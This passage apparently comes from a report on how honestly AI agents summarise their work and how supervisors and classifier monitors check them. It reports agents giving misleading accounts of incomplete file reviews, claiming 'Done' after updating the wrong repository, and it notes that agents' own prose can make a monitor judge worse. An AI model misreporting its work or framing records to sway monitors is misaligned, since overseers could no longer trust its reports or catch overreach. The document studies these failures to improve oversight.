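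The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because nobody has tested the same models without it. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be a different skill from admitting to stopping halfway through a possible one. An agent that stops halfway could have finished the work, so a grader may mark it down for saying that it didn't.

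Results for one model can differ greatly between tests. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by the marketing company blog Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of 100 runs and misled the reader in 40 of those 53. Training may have improved the kind of summary that Anthropic measures but not the model's honesty in other tasks. Newer models are not always more honest, either. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

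### Why a summary can carry less than a plain record

A well-written summary may tell the supervisor less than a bare list of commands. The agent that updated the wrong repository reported "Done", the same word it would have used after updating the right one. A list of its commands would have shown which repository it updated. A fluent summary can also hide omissions, since a reader can't tell from a well-written review of forty files that the folder contained sixty.

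The agent's prose can even make a reader worse at judging the record. Anthropic's classifier normally sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the output of the commands, the classifier did worse on a set of only 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that extra information does no harm only for an ideal reader. Anthropic thinks that a short record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Because Anthropic added the messages and the output together, the result doesn't show which of them caused the decline.

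With the record cut further, to the commands alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's words were worth including because they determine what counts as going too far, much like the restriction Hossain and colleagues put at the top of their approval prompt.

A full record is more useful to a reader who knows what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra the agent's report and the log, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60 percent of them. When they had it check each claim against the same log, with a list of typical errors as a guide, it found 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms.

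A supervisor or monitoring program could also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Software can fill in some fields of a report directly from the log. A line such as "opened 40 of 60 files" would have exposed all 774 incomplete reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues, whatever the agent wrote below it. It would not have shown how thoroughly the agent read the files. In about one in six of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.
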